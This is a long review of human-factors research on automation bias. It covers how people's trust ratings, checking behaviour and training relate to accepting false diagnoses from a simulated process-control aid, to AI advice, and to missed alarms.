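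One reason is that reliance also depends on workload and self-confidence, as Lee and See pointed out. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, adds that people will ignore an aid they trust if they enjoy doing the task themselves, and will use one they distrust if their employer insists. In Patton's first experiment, a simulated warehouse task, people used the automation more when their trust in it was high and their confidence in themselves was low. Two operators might both rate their trust in AFIRA at 8 out of 10, but if one rates her confidence in herself at 9 and the other at 5, they will probably treat its diagnoses differently. Ratings are also hard to compare between people, because one person's 7 may mean the same level of trust as another person's 9.

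These studies measure dependence, which is different from commission errors. Most aids are right most of the time, so a person who verifies every diagnosis will still agree with nearly all of them. Patton's average is therefore indirect evidence about who accepts wrong outputs, and the correlation with commission errors alone could be higher or lower.

Studies of monitoring come closer to the verification score because they record how much people look at the automation or the data behind it. Patton gives an average correlation of −.31 between trust and monitoring measured from eye movements, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. This result is fragile because it averages three correlations from two studies, with 41 people in all, and two of the three come from the same 35 drivers. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation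 Trust and Attention* also describes empirical findings on the subject as scarce.

Patton left a third study out of this average. Richard Pak and colleagues had let 45 people ask for additional information before accepting or rejecting the automation's suggestion. The correlation with trust was .35 in the opposite direction, so people with more trust asked for more information. Patton excluded the study because asking for information takes more effort than glancing at a display. That is a fair distinction, but AutoCAMS also requires a click for every reading, which makes the excluded study the closest match of the three. Counting the readings people open is a better way to measure how much they check an aid like AFIRA than asking how much they trust it.

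Ratings and behaviour can also change differently over time in the same people. Manzey and colleagues exposed one group to a false diagnosis early in their second experiment. The group's trust ratings fell and then slowly recovered as AFIRA went back to being right, but their checking stayed almost complete throughout. By the third block, anyone judging from the ratings alone would have wrongly concluded that the group had relaxed its checking.

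### Trust in advice from AI

Studies of AI advice have found what looks like a stronger link between stated trust and acceptance of wrong answers. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), 60 lay people answered school science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant that was right about 70% of the time. They first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer and its stated confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Each rating therefore came before the next piece of advice and could be used to predict how the person would respond to it.

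Srinivasan and Thomason looked at problems on which the person and the assistant initially disagreed. When the assistant was wrong, people switched to its answer more often if their last trust rating had been high, with correlations between .50 and .78 across the three versions of the experiment. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

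These correlations are not comparable with Patton's .15, although they look far larger. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped everyone's decisions by the trust rating that preceded them, calculated the share of switches at each rating, and correlated the ratings with those shares. This averages away most of the variation between single decisions. Suppose people switch in 20 of 100 decisions that follow a trust rating of 3, 30 of 100 that follow a 6, and 40 of 100 that follow a 9. The three shares lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. Across the 300 separate decisions, the correlation is only about .18, because most people keep their own answer at every level of trust.

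The pooled data also mix changes within a person with differences between people. Someone who knows little science gains more from the assistant, has good reason to trust it more, and will also switch to its answer more often when it is wrong. Trust and acceptance would therefore be correlated even if nobody's behaviour changed when their trust did.

Doctors also accepted more correct advice when they trusted the assistant more. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason describe very high or low trust as a bias that clouds judgement. Their figures could also fit a simpler explanation, that trust makes people more willing to switch whether the advice is good or bad, but has little effect on their ability to tell the difference.

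They also mention earlier studies in which a general propensity to trust did not predict how much people relied on AI. This agrees with the poor record of complacency questionnaires. A recent rating of trust in a specific assistant, made after seeing how its last answer turned out, seems to predict reliance better than people's descriptions of their own character.

Other recent work often stops short of measuring behaviour. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about the use of generative AI, reports that a three-question trust scale predicted people's intention to rely on a system. It also notes that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgement. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which deals with chatbots, calls trust a predictor of reliance and consequently of overreliance. But reliance need not lead to overreliance, because a person who relies on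 a chatbot for nearly everything but looks up each important claim will rarely accept a wrong one.

Prior experience with AI is a different predictor from trust, though it might influence trust. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with such experience abandoned a correct answer after wrong AI advice 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for people without it. The experienced group was also slightly less willing to take correct advice when their own answer was wrong (47.1% against 51.0%). They seem to have been somewhat harder to persuade in general, especially when the advice was wrong. But people choose whether to use AI, so the experience itself may not have caused this difference.

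In ordinary use, people may not be able to tell from past experience with an AI model whether it deserves trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed questions with AI advisers. People who never saw the correct answers switched to the model's answer about as often when all its earlier answers had been wrong as when it had made no mistakes. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment learned the correct answer after every case, but doctors treating real patients seldom learn it so promptly. Trust ratings may predict less when people never find out how good the advice was.

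### What else could link checking and error

The verification score predicted who would accept the false diagnosis much better than these ratings did, at least in one small experiment, but that does not show that skipping checks caused the error. Bahner and colleagues grouped participants by whether they accepted the false diagnosis and compared how the two groups had behaved before it, rather than assigning participants to check a lot or a little.

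Differences in participants' understanding or effort may have affected both how much they checked and whether they accepted the false diagnosis. All of them had practised finding faults by hand in a four-hour session the day before, but some will have learned the system better than others. A person who knows what the flow rate should be when a valve leaks has more reason to open that reading and is more likely to recognize a value that does not fit. The experimenters had also warned everyone to cross-check AFIRA, and conscientious participants may have both opened more readings and thought harder about them.

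Skill could also hide part of the link, because the score in this experiment was based on all relevant readings, not just the necessary ones. A participant who understood the faults well might have opened only the decisive readings, scored perhaps 60%, and still caught the false diagnosis. But the six people who rejected the diagnosis averaged 89%, and that average would have been lower if several of them had worked this way. This suggests that they stood out more for being thorough than for knowing which readings to open.

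In the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some participants had encountered false diagnoses in training and checked more thoroughly afterwards, so differences in training could explain part of the link between checking and error. This is less of a problem in the experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, where the training concerned missed alarms and the two training groups did not differ in how they checked diagnoses or how often they accepted the false one.

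A better test would change only how much people check, for instance by showing half of the participants all the necessary readings automatically. Far fewer people in that half should accept the false diagnosis if skipped readings are the main problem, but if the problem is understanding, many will still accept it despite seeing readings that contradict it. Training with false diagnoses would be a less clean test, because it may make people more suspicious as well as more thorough.

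The simple explanation does not account for one result from Manzey and colleagues' first experiment. People who accepted the false diagnosis and people who rejected it did not differ significantly in how many of the necessary readings they had opened beforehand. Participants in that experiment routinely opened nearly all of these readings, so scores could differ only slightly between the two groups.

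## Accepting a false diagnosis after looking at all the evidence

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 people who accepted the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Skipped readings can't explain those 11 errors, so something must have gone wrong after the readings appeared on the screen and before the operator sent the repair order.

### Three routes to a commission error

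Suppose the pressure reading in a cabin is falling and an aid diagnoses a faulty sensor, when a nitrogen valve is actually blocked. If the aid were right, nitrogen would be flowing at its normal rate, but the flow meter shows a much lower one. An operator could accept the diagnosis without opening the flow meter. They could open it and fail to take in the number. Or they could read the number, realize it doesn't fit the diagnosis, and decide the aid is probably right anyway.

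In 1999, Skitka's team allowed that commission errors could come from incomplete checking or from discounting, which means giving too little weight to contrary evidence one has noticed. Manzey and colleagues added a case in between, in which a person looks at the evidence but doesn't notice that it contradicts the aid. They call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Because the person consults the evidence but misses the contradiction, the effect doesn't fit neatly into either the weak or the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe.

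The distinction has practical consequences. Making the flow meter easier to open would help people who skip it, but not those who open it without reading it. People who discount the meter would need a reason to believe it over the aid. The three routes should leave different traces:

| Route | Necessary readings opened | Time spent on the contradictory reading | Answer when asked straight afterwards |
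|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | Not all | None, if that is the one left out | Does not know the missing value |
| Looking without taking in | All | About as long as usual | Wrong value, or none |
| Discounting | All | Probably longer than usual | Correct value |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. An operator might dismiss a contradiction so quickly that it takes no extra time, or might notice it and forget it before anyone asks. Relying on the click log can also misclassify operators. An operator who opens two of the three necessary readings, sees that one contradicts the aid and ignores it is counted as an incomplete checker, although the mistake was discounting the contradiction.

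### Eighteen errors with three versions of the aid

The 56 engineering students in the first 2012 experiment spent a day learning to diagnose every possible fault by hand. On the second day, Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned 14 of them to continue working by hand and gave the other 42 one of three versions of AFIRA, which differed in their degree of automation. The simplest displayed only a diagnosis. Another added a list of actions for the operator to carry out. The most automated carried out the actions itself once the operator confirmed the diagnosis.

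The students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aided groups used AFIRA in the three blocks in between. AFIRA gave the false diagnosis at the end of the fourth block, after 18 correct ones.

Until the false diagnosis, AFIRA had been a real help. Almost all of the aided groups' first repair orders were correct, compared with 91% in the manual group. People with the most automated version gained the most: they ordered the right repair after 20.9 seconds on average, compared with about 28 in the other aided groups, and reported the largest drop in workload. But in the last block, when they had to work without AFIRA, they were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range than in the first block, whereas the other aided groups had improved considerably. No aided group showed signs of having become worse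 at diagnosing faults by hand, so lost skill is an unlikely reason for accepting the false diagnosis.

The error rate was 42.9% with the simplest version, 50% with the list of actions and 35.7% with the most automated version. These differences were not significant, although Manzey and colleagues had expected more errors with more automation.

Opening all the necessary readings gave surprisingly little protection. Eleven people did so and still accepted a diagnosis that the readings contradicted. Another 24 people rejected the diagnosis, but Manzey and colleagues do not report how many of them had checked it completely. The acceptance rate among complete checkers was therefore at least 31% (11 of 35), and higher if any of the 24 had skipped a reading. In the manual group, where people had only the readings to go on, one person in 14 (7%) got the same fault wrong. With so few people, the difference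 could be due to chance, but the manual group's result makes it hard to argue that the readings were too obscure to use.

Those who caught the error and those who missed it did differ in how long they spent on each reading they opened. While AFIRA was right, the two groups took equally long. When it gave the false diagnosis, the people who went on to reject it slowed down sharply, while those who accepted it kept to their usual pace. The published test result corresponds to a correlation of about .5 between time per reading and rejecting the diagnosis.

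Manzey and colleagues infer that those who slowed down had noticed a mismatch and were studying it. They think the others kept opening the readings, as instructed, but had stopped paying attention to them. This is plausible, but it relies on averages. The comparison covers all 18 people who made the error, including the seven whose checks were incomplete, so one or two of the 11 complete checkers could have noticed the mismatch and slowed down without changing the average much. Slowing down was also probably a result of noticing the mismatch, not the cause, so telling operators to spend longer on each reading might achieve very little.

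### More laborious checks

People also skipped more of a check when it took more work. The share of steps they completed fell from 97.6% for the easiest faults to 93.1% for those that took three or four readings and 91.1% for the hardest, which took two readings and two interventions in the system. They must have become more likely to skip any given step, because having more steps to skip would not by itself lower the share completed.

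Small declines add up over a whole check. If each skipped step were independent of the others, people would complete about 95% of the two-step checks and only 69% of the four-step ones. The skipped steps were probably concentrated among certain people and checks, which would make the gap smaller.

On the hardest faults, the group with the most automated version completed significantly fewer steps than the other two. Most of them opened the readings but left out the interventions. Manzey and colleagues think this was a habit carried over from the repairs. AFIRA did everything for this group after a repair order, so they never had to intervene in the system at that stage, and they seem to have stopped intervening before it as well. The readings fitted two different faults, and only an intervention could show which was present. Anyone who checked only which readings the group had opened would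 have found nothing missing.

### Asking people what they had just seen

Manzey and colleagues did not consider the timing data conclusive, so in a second experiment they gave 88 other students the most automated version of AFIRA and questioned them about the readings. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) explain in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment, that the simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected a false diagnosis at the end. The participant then had to state what AFIRA had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how the critical values related to each other.

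Of the 88 people, half of whom had already seen AFIRA fail once, only 11 accepted the false diagnosis. Six of the 11 had checked it incompletely. The other five had opened everything they needed, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it was much lower. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two values, although the log showed that he had opened both. Only one of the 11 knew about the contradiction, and he could not give a clear reason for following AFIRA.

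These four seem unlikely to have noticed the contradiction and then forgotten it. They had little time to forget, and only four of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. Those 77 are not an ideal comparison, though, because most of them had presumably just based their decision on a value that did not fit, which is easy to remember. Interrupting some people after they had confirmed a correct diagnosis would have provided a better comparison. If many of them could not report the nitrogen flow either, forgetting an unremarkable reading would be normal. That still would not explain why anyone would forget a contradiction moments after recognizing it, so poor memory explains the wrong answers more convincingly than the wrong decisions.

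Confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes, is harder to dismiss. Manzey and colleagues consider it unlikely because the participants were well trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted AFIRA. That is a good argument that people didn't see a low flow and convince themselves it fitted the diagnosis, but a weaker one that the diagnosis didn't influence what they saw. The false diagnosis implied a standard nitrogen flow, and three people reported that value when they could have said they did not know. They may have glanced at the meter and seen what they expected, or taken in nothing and worked out the value from the diagnosis when asked. The questionnaire can't distinguish these possibilities, but in both cases the person opened the meter without finding out what it showed.

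Misunderstanding is the least likely of the rival explanations. Participants in both experiments had to pass a test to take part, and in the first, nearly everyone in the manual group solved the critical fault. Someone who misunderstands a reading should still be able to repeat it correctly, but these three got the reading itself wrong. The case of the participant who could not recall how two values related is less clear. He may have looked at the values without paying attention, as Reichenbach and colleagues assume, or he may never have known which relation to look for.

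The samples are too small to establish how common each route is. Four of five people who made a complete check misreported what they had seen (95% confidence interval about 38% to 96%). Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 people who accepted a false diagnosis had checked it completely (55%, interval about 38% to 72%). Complete checks preceded a substantial share of the errors in AutoCAMS, but the evidence that inattention usually caused those errors is much weaker. It consists of one difference in timing and the answers of four people.

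### Whether people dismiss contradictions they have noticed

Only one of the 11 errors was a clear case of discounting, which suggests that discounting is uncommon. Skitka had tested for it more directly in the 1990s by giving people the contradictory evidence in writing, in three studies described in her report to NASA.

In one of them, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The flight computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. After answering questions that checked their understanding, the students decided which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the situation, which differed in the reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

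On average, the students showed no preference for the computer or the gauges, and when one was more reliable, most of them followed it. If people discount gauges in favour of computers, the students should have sided with the computer more often than its reliability justified. Another 69 students made similar choices about an overheating car and 61 about a nuclear reactor, and they also showed no overall preference for the computer.

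Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look for other evidence, not because they undervalue it. The scenarios do make undervaluing a less plausible general explanation. But because the scenarios ensured that everyone had taken in both messages, they can't distinguish people who would not have looked at the other evidence from people who would have looked at it without taking it in.

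The averages also hide large differences between individuals. In the aircraft study, the students formed two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. In the reactor study, they were spread fairly evenly from always following the computer to always following the gauges. So some people may regularly discount readings even if most do not. The students also knew exactly how reliable each source was and had no other work to do, unlike an operator who has to judge an aid's reliability from experience while dealing with a falling oxygen level.

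People may also follow a wrong output because they prefer to be on the safe side. In the car and reactor studies, when one source indicated a problem and the other indicated that everything was fine, students tended to follow whichever called for action. They were particularly likely to do so when acting was safe, such as stopping the car in a good neighbourhood, or when failing to act could release radioactivity. A false alarm from an aid usually calls for action too, so someone with this preference can appear to be deferring to the aid. The preference can't explain the errors in AutoCAMS, where the fault was real and the operator had to order a repair whichever diagnosis they believed.

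### Pilots who remembered signs of a fire

Accepting a false diagnosis after looking at all the evidence may well have contributed to the errors in the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays like those of a Boeing 747-400. In flight, a message falsely reported an engine fire, and every pilot shut the engine down.

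When they described their decisions afterwards, 67% of the pilots remembered other signs of a fire that had not been there. Kathleen Mosier returned to this result a decade later in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009), where she writes that the pilots used these "phantom" memories to justify shutting down the engine. She attributes the memories to false coherence, a tendency to see what one expects instead of what is there, and suggests that experience can make it worse. An experienced pilot knows which indicators normally accompany an engine fire and can easily fill in the missing ones.

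Shutting down the engine could have been reasonable. An airliner can usually fly without one of its engines, but an uncontrolled fire could destroy it, so a pilot who noticed that the other signs of fire were missing might still have had good reason to discount that evidence and shut the engine down. A pilot who had reasoned this way should have been able to say so. Most of the pilots instead cited evidence that did not exist, which suggests that they had never noticed it was missing.

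But the pilots gave their accounts after the event, so the false memories may have formed while they were explaining a decision they had already made. The study also has no comparison group, since no pilot left the engine running. Pilots who had correctly ignored the message might have misremembered the display just as often. The 67% is therefore good evidence that people can sincerely report confirmation they never had, but not that such mistakes caused the shutdowns.

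The AutoCAMS participants answered the questionnaire immediately after the decision, so their memories had less time to change, but three students still reported a value that fitted the false diagnosis. A group of airline pilots made a similar mistake in a very different task, which makes it less likely that either result was peculiar to the simulator or to inexperienced participants.

### Clicks as proof of review

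An organization that uses a decision aid may want proof that its staff review the output, and a log of what they opened is the easiest proof to collect. By that standard, 16 of the 29 people who accepted a false diagnosis in the two 2012 experiments had done everything required of them. An investigator with only the log would probably have concluded, apparently wrongly, that the readings were ambiguous or that the operators had made a difficult judgement call.

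Making people open every reading before they can approve a diagnosis would prevent incomplete checks, but it might not prevent many errors. Some people who now skip readings would presumably open them just to get to the next screen. Having operators explain their decisions afterwards would not be enough either, because the pilots' explanations were sincere but wrong. Someone would have to compare each explanation with what the instruments had shown.

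A stricter test would require operators to report what a reading shows during the check. For example, before ordering a repair, they might have to enter the nitrogen flow and indicate whether it is what the diagnosis implies. The three students who thought the flow was standard would have had to look again, or would have entered a value that the software could immediately flag as wrong. Manzey and colleagues did not test anything like this. However, it would make every check more laborious, and the participants in their first experiment did the laborious checks less thoroughly. It also would not stop someone who understands the contradiction and trusts the aid anyway.

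On the false diagnosis, time per reading separated the operators who caught the error from those who missed it better than clicks did. Over the 18 correct diagnoses, however, the two groups had spent the same time on each reading and had not differed detectably in how many of the necessary readings they opened. A supervisor who watched these operators only while the aid was right could not have told from their clicks or timing which of them were still reading the numbers.

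## Training with false diagnoses and with missed alarms

Supervisors who can't always tell in advance who will accept a false diagnosis can try to train everyone to check more. In failure training, the aid sometimes fails during practice, so that users experience its errors instead of only hearing about them. The Berlin group tested this in two AutoCAMS experiments, one with false diagnoses and one with missed alarms. In both, people who had seen one of AFIRA's functions fail checked that function more afterwards, but apparently not the others.

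### A warning with and without failures

In the experiment with missed alarms, Bahner and colleagues trained participants to use AFIRA in three 20-minute units with ten faults in all, and warned everyone to cross-check it because it could fail. Half of the participants were in the information group, for whom AFIRA detected and diagnosed all ten faults correctly. The rest were in the experience group, for whom it gave no alarm for two faults and diagnosed the other eight correctly.

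A trainee who isn't watching the readings can sit through a missed alarm without learning that there was one. To prevent this, the experimenters asked participants to write down every fault, and told them after each unit how well they had done. Besides the two failures, the experience group therefore got practice in spotting a fault without an alarm, and feedback on whether they had spotted it. Comparing this group with the information group shows what the failures, practice and feedback together add to a warning, but not which of them made the difference.

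The experiment with false diagnoses came first. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper described it in a 2006 conference paper, and Bahner, Hüper and Manzey appear to have published the same experiment in full in 2008. It also compared people who had only been warned with people who had met rare failures in training, but in these failures AFIRA detected the fault and named the wrong cause. Trainees who act on the diagnosis can hardly overlook this kind of failure, because the repair doesn't work.

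| | Training with false diagnoses (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey) | Training with missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 24 | 23 |
| Checking of diagnoses | More thorough in the experience group | No detectable difference between groups |
| Watching between alarms | No detectable difference between groups | 19.06 clicks a minute in the experience group, 14.43 in the information group |
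| Commission errors | 5 people in all | 17 people in all, almost equally divided between the groups |

### What the missed alarms changed

After training with missed alarms, the experience group opened about a third more readings between alarms than the information group. Bahner and colleagues measured this before the first nine faults of the test, all of which AFIRA handled correctly, so the experience group kept watching more closely without any new failure to remind them. The size of the effect is very uncertain, though, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published test result, of practically zero to about nine clicks a minute.

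The extra monitoring seems to have helped when AFIRA gave no alarm for the tenth fault. In the experience group, 18.2% overlooked the fault, compared with 80% in the information group, who had all been told less than three hours earlier that AFIRA could fail. These percentages correspond to two of eleven people and eight of ten, so a few participants must be missing from the count, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

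The difference had disappeared by the next missed alarm, three faults later. The rate in the information group had fallen to 22.2%, while the rate in the experience group stayed at 18.2%. The information group seems to have learned about as much from a single missed alarm during the test as the experience group had learned from its training. The fall could instead mean that this fault was easier to notice, but then the experience group should have improved a little too.

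The training therefore mainly protected people at the first failure. This advantage is small in the laboratory, where people can learn from one failure and meet the next within the hour. It matters more in a plant where the alarm function fails once in several years, because the first missed alarm an operator meets may be the only one.

The same training had no detectable effect on how participants checked diagnoses or on commission errors. By the time AFIRA gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth fault, at the end of the test, the experience group had seen it miss four faults, two in training and two in the test. They knew it was fallible, but most of them still accepted the diagnosis.

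### How specific the effect was

Bahner and colleagues conclude that operators can distinguish between the more and less reliable functions of a single device. Lee and See call this high functional specificity. It is usually desirable, because a failure of the alarm function is not by itself a reason to doubt the diagnoses.

Each experiment supports this with a finding of no difference, but neither finding is strong on its own. In the experiment with missed alarms, judging from the spread of the verification scores, the two groups' averages would have had to differ by roughly 25 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Missed alarms could therefore have made people check diagnoses somewhat more thoroughly without the experiment detecting it. In the experiment with false diagnoses, the researchers had not planned the analysis of watching between alarms, and they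 later wrote that it did not allow a clear interpretation.

The two experiments are more convincing together. The click rate rose after training with missed alarms, and the verification score rose after training with false diagnoses, so both measures can detect an effect of training. If failures of any kind had made people generally suspicious of AFIRA, both measures should have risen in both experiments. Instead, each rose only when the corresponding function had failed. Sampling error in both experiments could produce this pattern, but it is also what one would expect if the effect was specific to the function that failed.

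It is unclear whether a change in trust explains this effect, because Bahner and colleagues took all their measures in the experiment with missed alarms from the log of clicks and the state of the subsystems, and did not use trust ratings. Participants in the experience group may have come to trust the alarm function less, or they may have picked up a routine of checking the tanks every so often because the experimenter had told them that they had missed a leak. Such a habit would also be specific to one function, since a routine for finding faults that trigger no alarm is of no use for testing a diagnosis. The difference may not matter much to a trainer, except that a habit might survive a long run of correct alarms better than reduced trust would.

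### Whether distrust spreads

An earlier study, Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), had suggested the opposite. When people running a simulated process plant distrusted one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another function of that component less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component or to other systems. Because AFIRA's alarms and diagnoses come from the same device, this result suggests that people who had seen it miss alarms would also doubt its diagnoses.

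One possible explanation is that Muir and Moray asked people how much they trusted the automation, while the Berlin group counted what people checked. An operator might rate everything about AFIRA lower after a missed alarm and still see no need to open more readings before a repair.

The functions also differed in kind. Muir and Moray's plant pasteurised milk, and its automatic pump could fail by not delivering the requested flow or by displaying the wrong flow. Suppose an operator requests a flow of 50 and the display shows 55. The operator can't tell from these numbers alone whether the pump or the display is wrong, so it makes sense to doubt both. But an operator who finds a leak that AFIRA never announced knows that the alarm function failed.

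*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020) rebuilt the pasteurisation plant and repeated the experiment with 12 students. The analysis excluded three who let the plant crash. The pump's response to a request could be exact, 10% too high or randomly wrong, and so could its display. Overall trust was lower when the display was randomly wrong than when it was accurate (74.93 against 82.99 on a scale of 100). But when Lee asked separately about trust in the pump's control and in its display, the errors had no significant effect on either rating.

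This is only weak evidence against Muir and Moray, because nine people is a very small sample and some of the errors may have been too small to notice, in which case they couldn't have caused distrust that spread. The random error in the pump's response was typically about 2% of the requested flow, and the operators gave the pump's control their highest average rating (86.03) in a condition that included this error.

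Related research examines systems with several aids, some reliable and some not. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, review this research and distinguish component-specific trust, in which a failure affects trust only in the aid that failed, from system-wide trust, in which it also affects trust in the others. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray found component-specific trust in a pasteurisation plant where one of three automated subsystems sometimes failed. Most later studies, with aids that monitored aircraft gauges or drones that identified targets, found that one unreliable aid lowered trust in the reliable ones. Neither giving people feedback on each aid's performance nor giving four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes prevented this.

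Lopez and colleagues had 82 students use a simulated smart-home app to set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or by delegating a room to a voice assistant. Some students had one assistant for the whole house, and others had a different one, with its own voice, for each room. All the lights worked for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48 trials, the automation failed 40% of the time in the living room and never failed in the other three rooms.

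With four voices, trust in the living-room automation fell from 44.66 to 23.76 out of 100, and trust in the other rooms hardly changed. With one voice, trust in the living room fell by a similar amount but rose in the other rooms, for example from 45.24 to 67.80 for the bedroom, so distrust did not spread. The students evidently knew which room had the problem, and the rooms that worked may have looked better by comparison. Lopez and colleagues count the result with one voice as system-wide trust because the ratings of all the rooms changed when one room failed. The number of voices made no detectable difference to how often students used the automation in each room. Overall, they used it less in the living room and more elsewhere.

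Distrust may have spread in so many of these studies but not in AutoCAMS because the aids in the gauge and drone studies all did the same job. If one drone misidentifies a target, another of the same type might too, whereas an aid that overlooks a leak may still be excellent at telling leaks from blockages. Practice could also play a part. Lopez and colleagues note that most studies of this kind give people less than an hour or so with the system, and that the only three to run over several days are among the few that found component-specific trust. The AutoCAMS results fit this pattern, since participants had two four-hour sessions.

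They also suspect that time pressure and side tasks lead people to treat a system as a single unit, because they have no time to use each part differently. This fits the AutoCAMS results less well, since participants had both and still seem to have treated the two functions separately.

People also judge a human and a machine separately when the two work together, according to *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026). In a simulated course-planning session with 157 participants, a human adviser sometimes missed an invalid course selection, which was corrected before the schedule was final. Participants who had seen the mistake trusted the adviser less, but their trust in the AI assistant stayed comparatively stable. However, a person and a piece of software are much easier to tell apart than two functions of one diagnostic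 aid.

### Obeying alarms and relying on silence

The closest parallel to the Berlin results comes from research on simple alarms, which don't diagnose faults. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, treat compliance with alarms and reliance on their silence as two responses that may or may not be independent. They would be independent in an ideal user. Given an alarm that often sounds for no reason but never misses a problem, such a user would check before obeying it but could safely ignore the gauges while it was silent. The same user would obey at once an alarm that never sounds falsely but sometimes misses problems, and would watch the gauges during its silence.

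In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people behave like this. They gave 32 students a joystick tracking task and a gauge to monitor, which was deliberately hard to read. In half of 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a button. Some students had no aid, some had an alarm that was always right, and two groups had an alarm that was right in 60% of trials. One group's alarm sounded in 32 of the 40 trials in which the gauge stayed in its safe range, and the other's stayed silent in 32 of the 40 trials in which it left that range. Both of these groups knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

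As the theory predicts, students whose alarm missed most faults watched the gauge more and tracked worse, but when the alarm sounded they responded as fast as students with a perfect alarm (0.37 and 0.41 seconds). Students whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a genuine one. They also tracked worse than students with a perfect alarm while their own was silent, even though it never missed a fault.

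The result for misses agrees with what Bahner and colleagues found, since missed alarms changed how people behaved during silence and left their response to AFIRA's output alone. This agreement is reassuring because the tasks, the failure rates and the measures were so different. (Other research on alarms has found small crossover effects in both directions, so the selectivity may be a matter of degree.)

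The two Berlin experiments cannot confirm or contradict the result for false alarms, because they trained people only with missed alarms or false diagnoses. When AFIRA gives a false diagnosis, the alarm itself is still right, so distrust could remain specific after false diagnoses and still spread after false alarms.

Dixon and colleagues offer several reasons why false alarms might have a wider effect. The interruptions alone could disturb the tracking. Users might also look at the gauge during silence to prepare for the next alarm, which they expect to have to check. Or, because false alarms are so noticeable and annoying, people might conclude that the aid is generally bad and stop distinguishing between its errors. Only this last reason involves distrust that spreads. If it's correct, it should apply to false diagnoses too, because a failed repair is noticeable and makes a good deal of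 work for the operator. People trained with false diagnoses didn't watch more between alarms, but this is weak evidence against it, because they had seen far fewer failures than the students with false alarms.

### Training with one failure and meeting the other

In the Berlin experiments, people trained with AFIRA and were tested on the same day. In an experiment published in 2016, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell waited a week before testing. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process plant with automatic fault repair. During training, the automation was fully reliable for one group, sometimes misdiagnosed the faults it detected for another, and sometimes failed to detect faults for the third. A week later, everyone worked with the plant for three hours, during which the automation misdiagnosed one fault and missed another.

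People who had trained with missed faults were highly prone to accept the automation's wrong diagnosis. One would predict this result from the two AutoCAMS experiments, and it is more informative because Sauer and colleagues used both kinds of failure in one experiment, with the same plant and test for everyone.

Practice with missed alarms might have no effect on whether people accept false diagnoses, or it could make them more likely to do so. A trainee who sees the automation miss some faults but correctly diagnose all the others might conclude that its diagnoses are always right. That would be true in training but dangerous to assume in a plant where diagnoses can be wrong. The nearly equal error rates in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues favour no effect, but only slightly, because 17 of 23 people accepted the false diagnosis, which left little room for the experience group to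 do noticeably worse than the information group.

The training in Sauer's experiment also left the groups with different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test a week later, when everyone used the same automation and saw the same failures. Similarly, the information group in AutoCAMS caught up on omission errors after one missed alarm. Trust can also recover after a failure if the aid goes back to being right, as the trust ratings did in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues. Training can evidently affect how much people trust an aid when they start work, but their own experience with it soon seems to matter more.

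### Wrong advice and missing advice

In Sauer's experiment, people made far more errors from following the automation when it misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, found much the same for the first failure people encounter. Their participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant, most of them with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice. A control group never had an aid.

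Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People whose advice had disappeared took longer to make the diagnosis but were only modestly less accurate. The experiment improves on earlier comparisons of the two failures, which, according to Wickens and colleagues, confounded the type of failure with how much people expected it.

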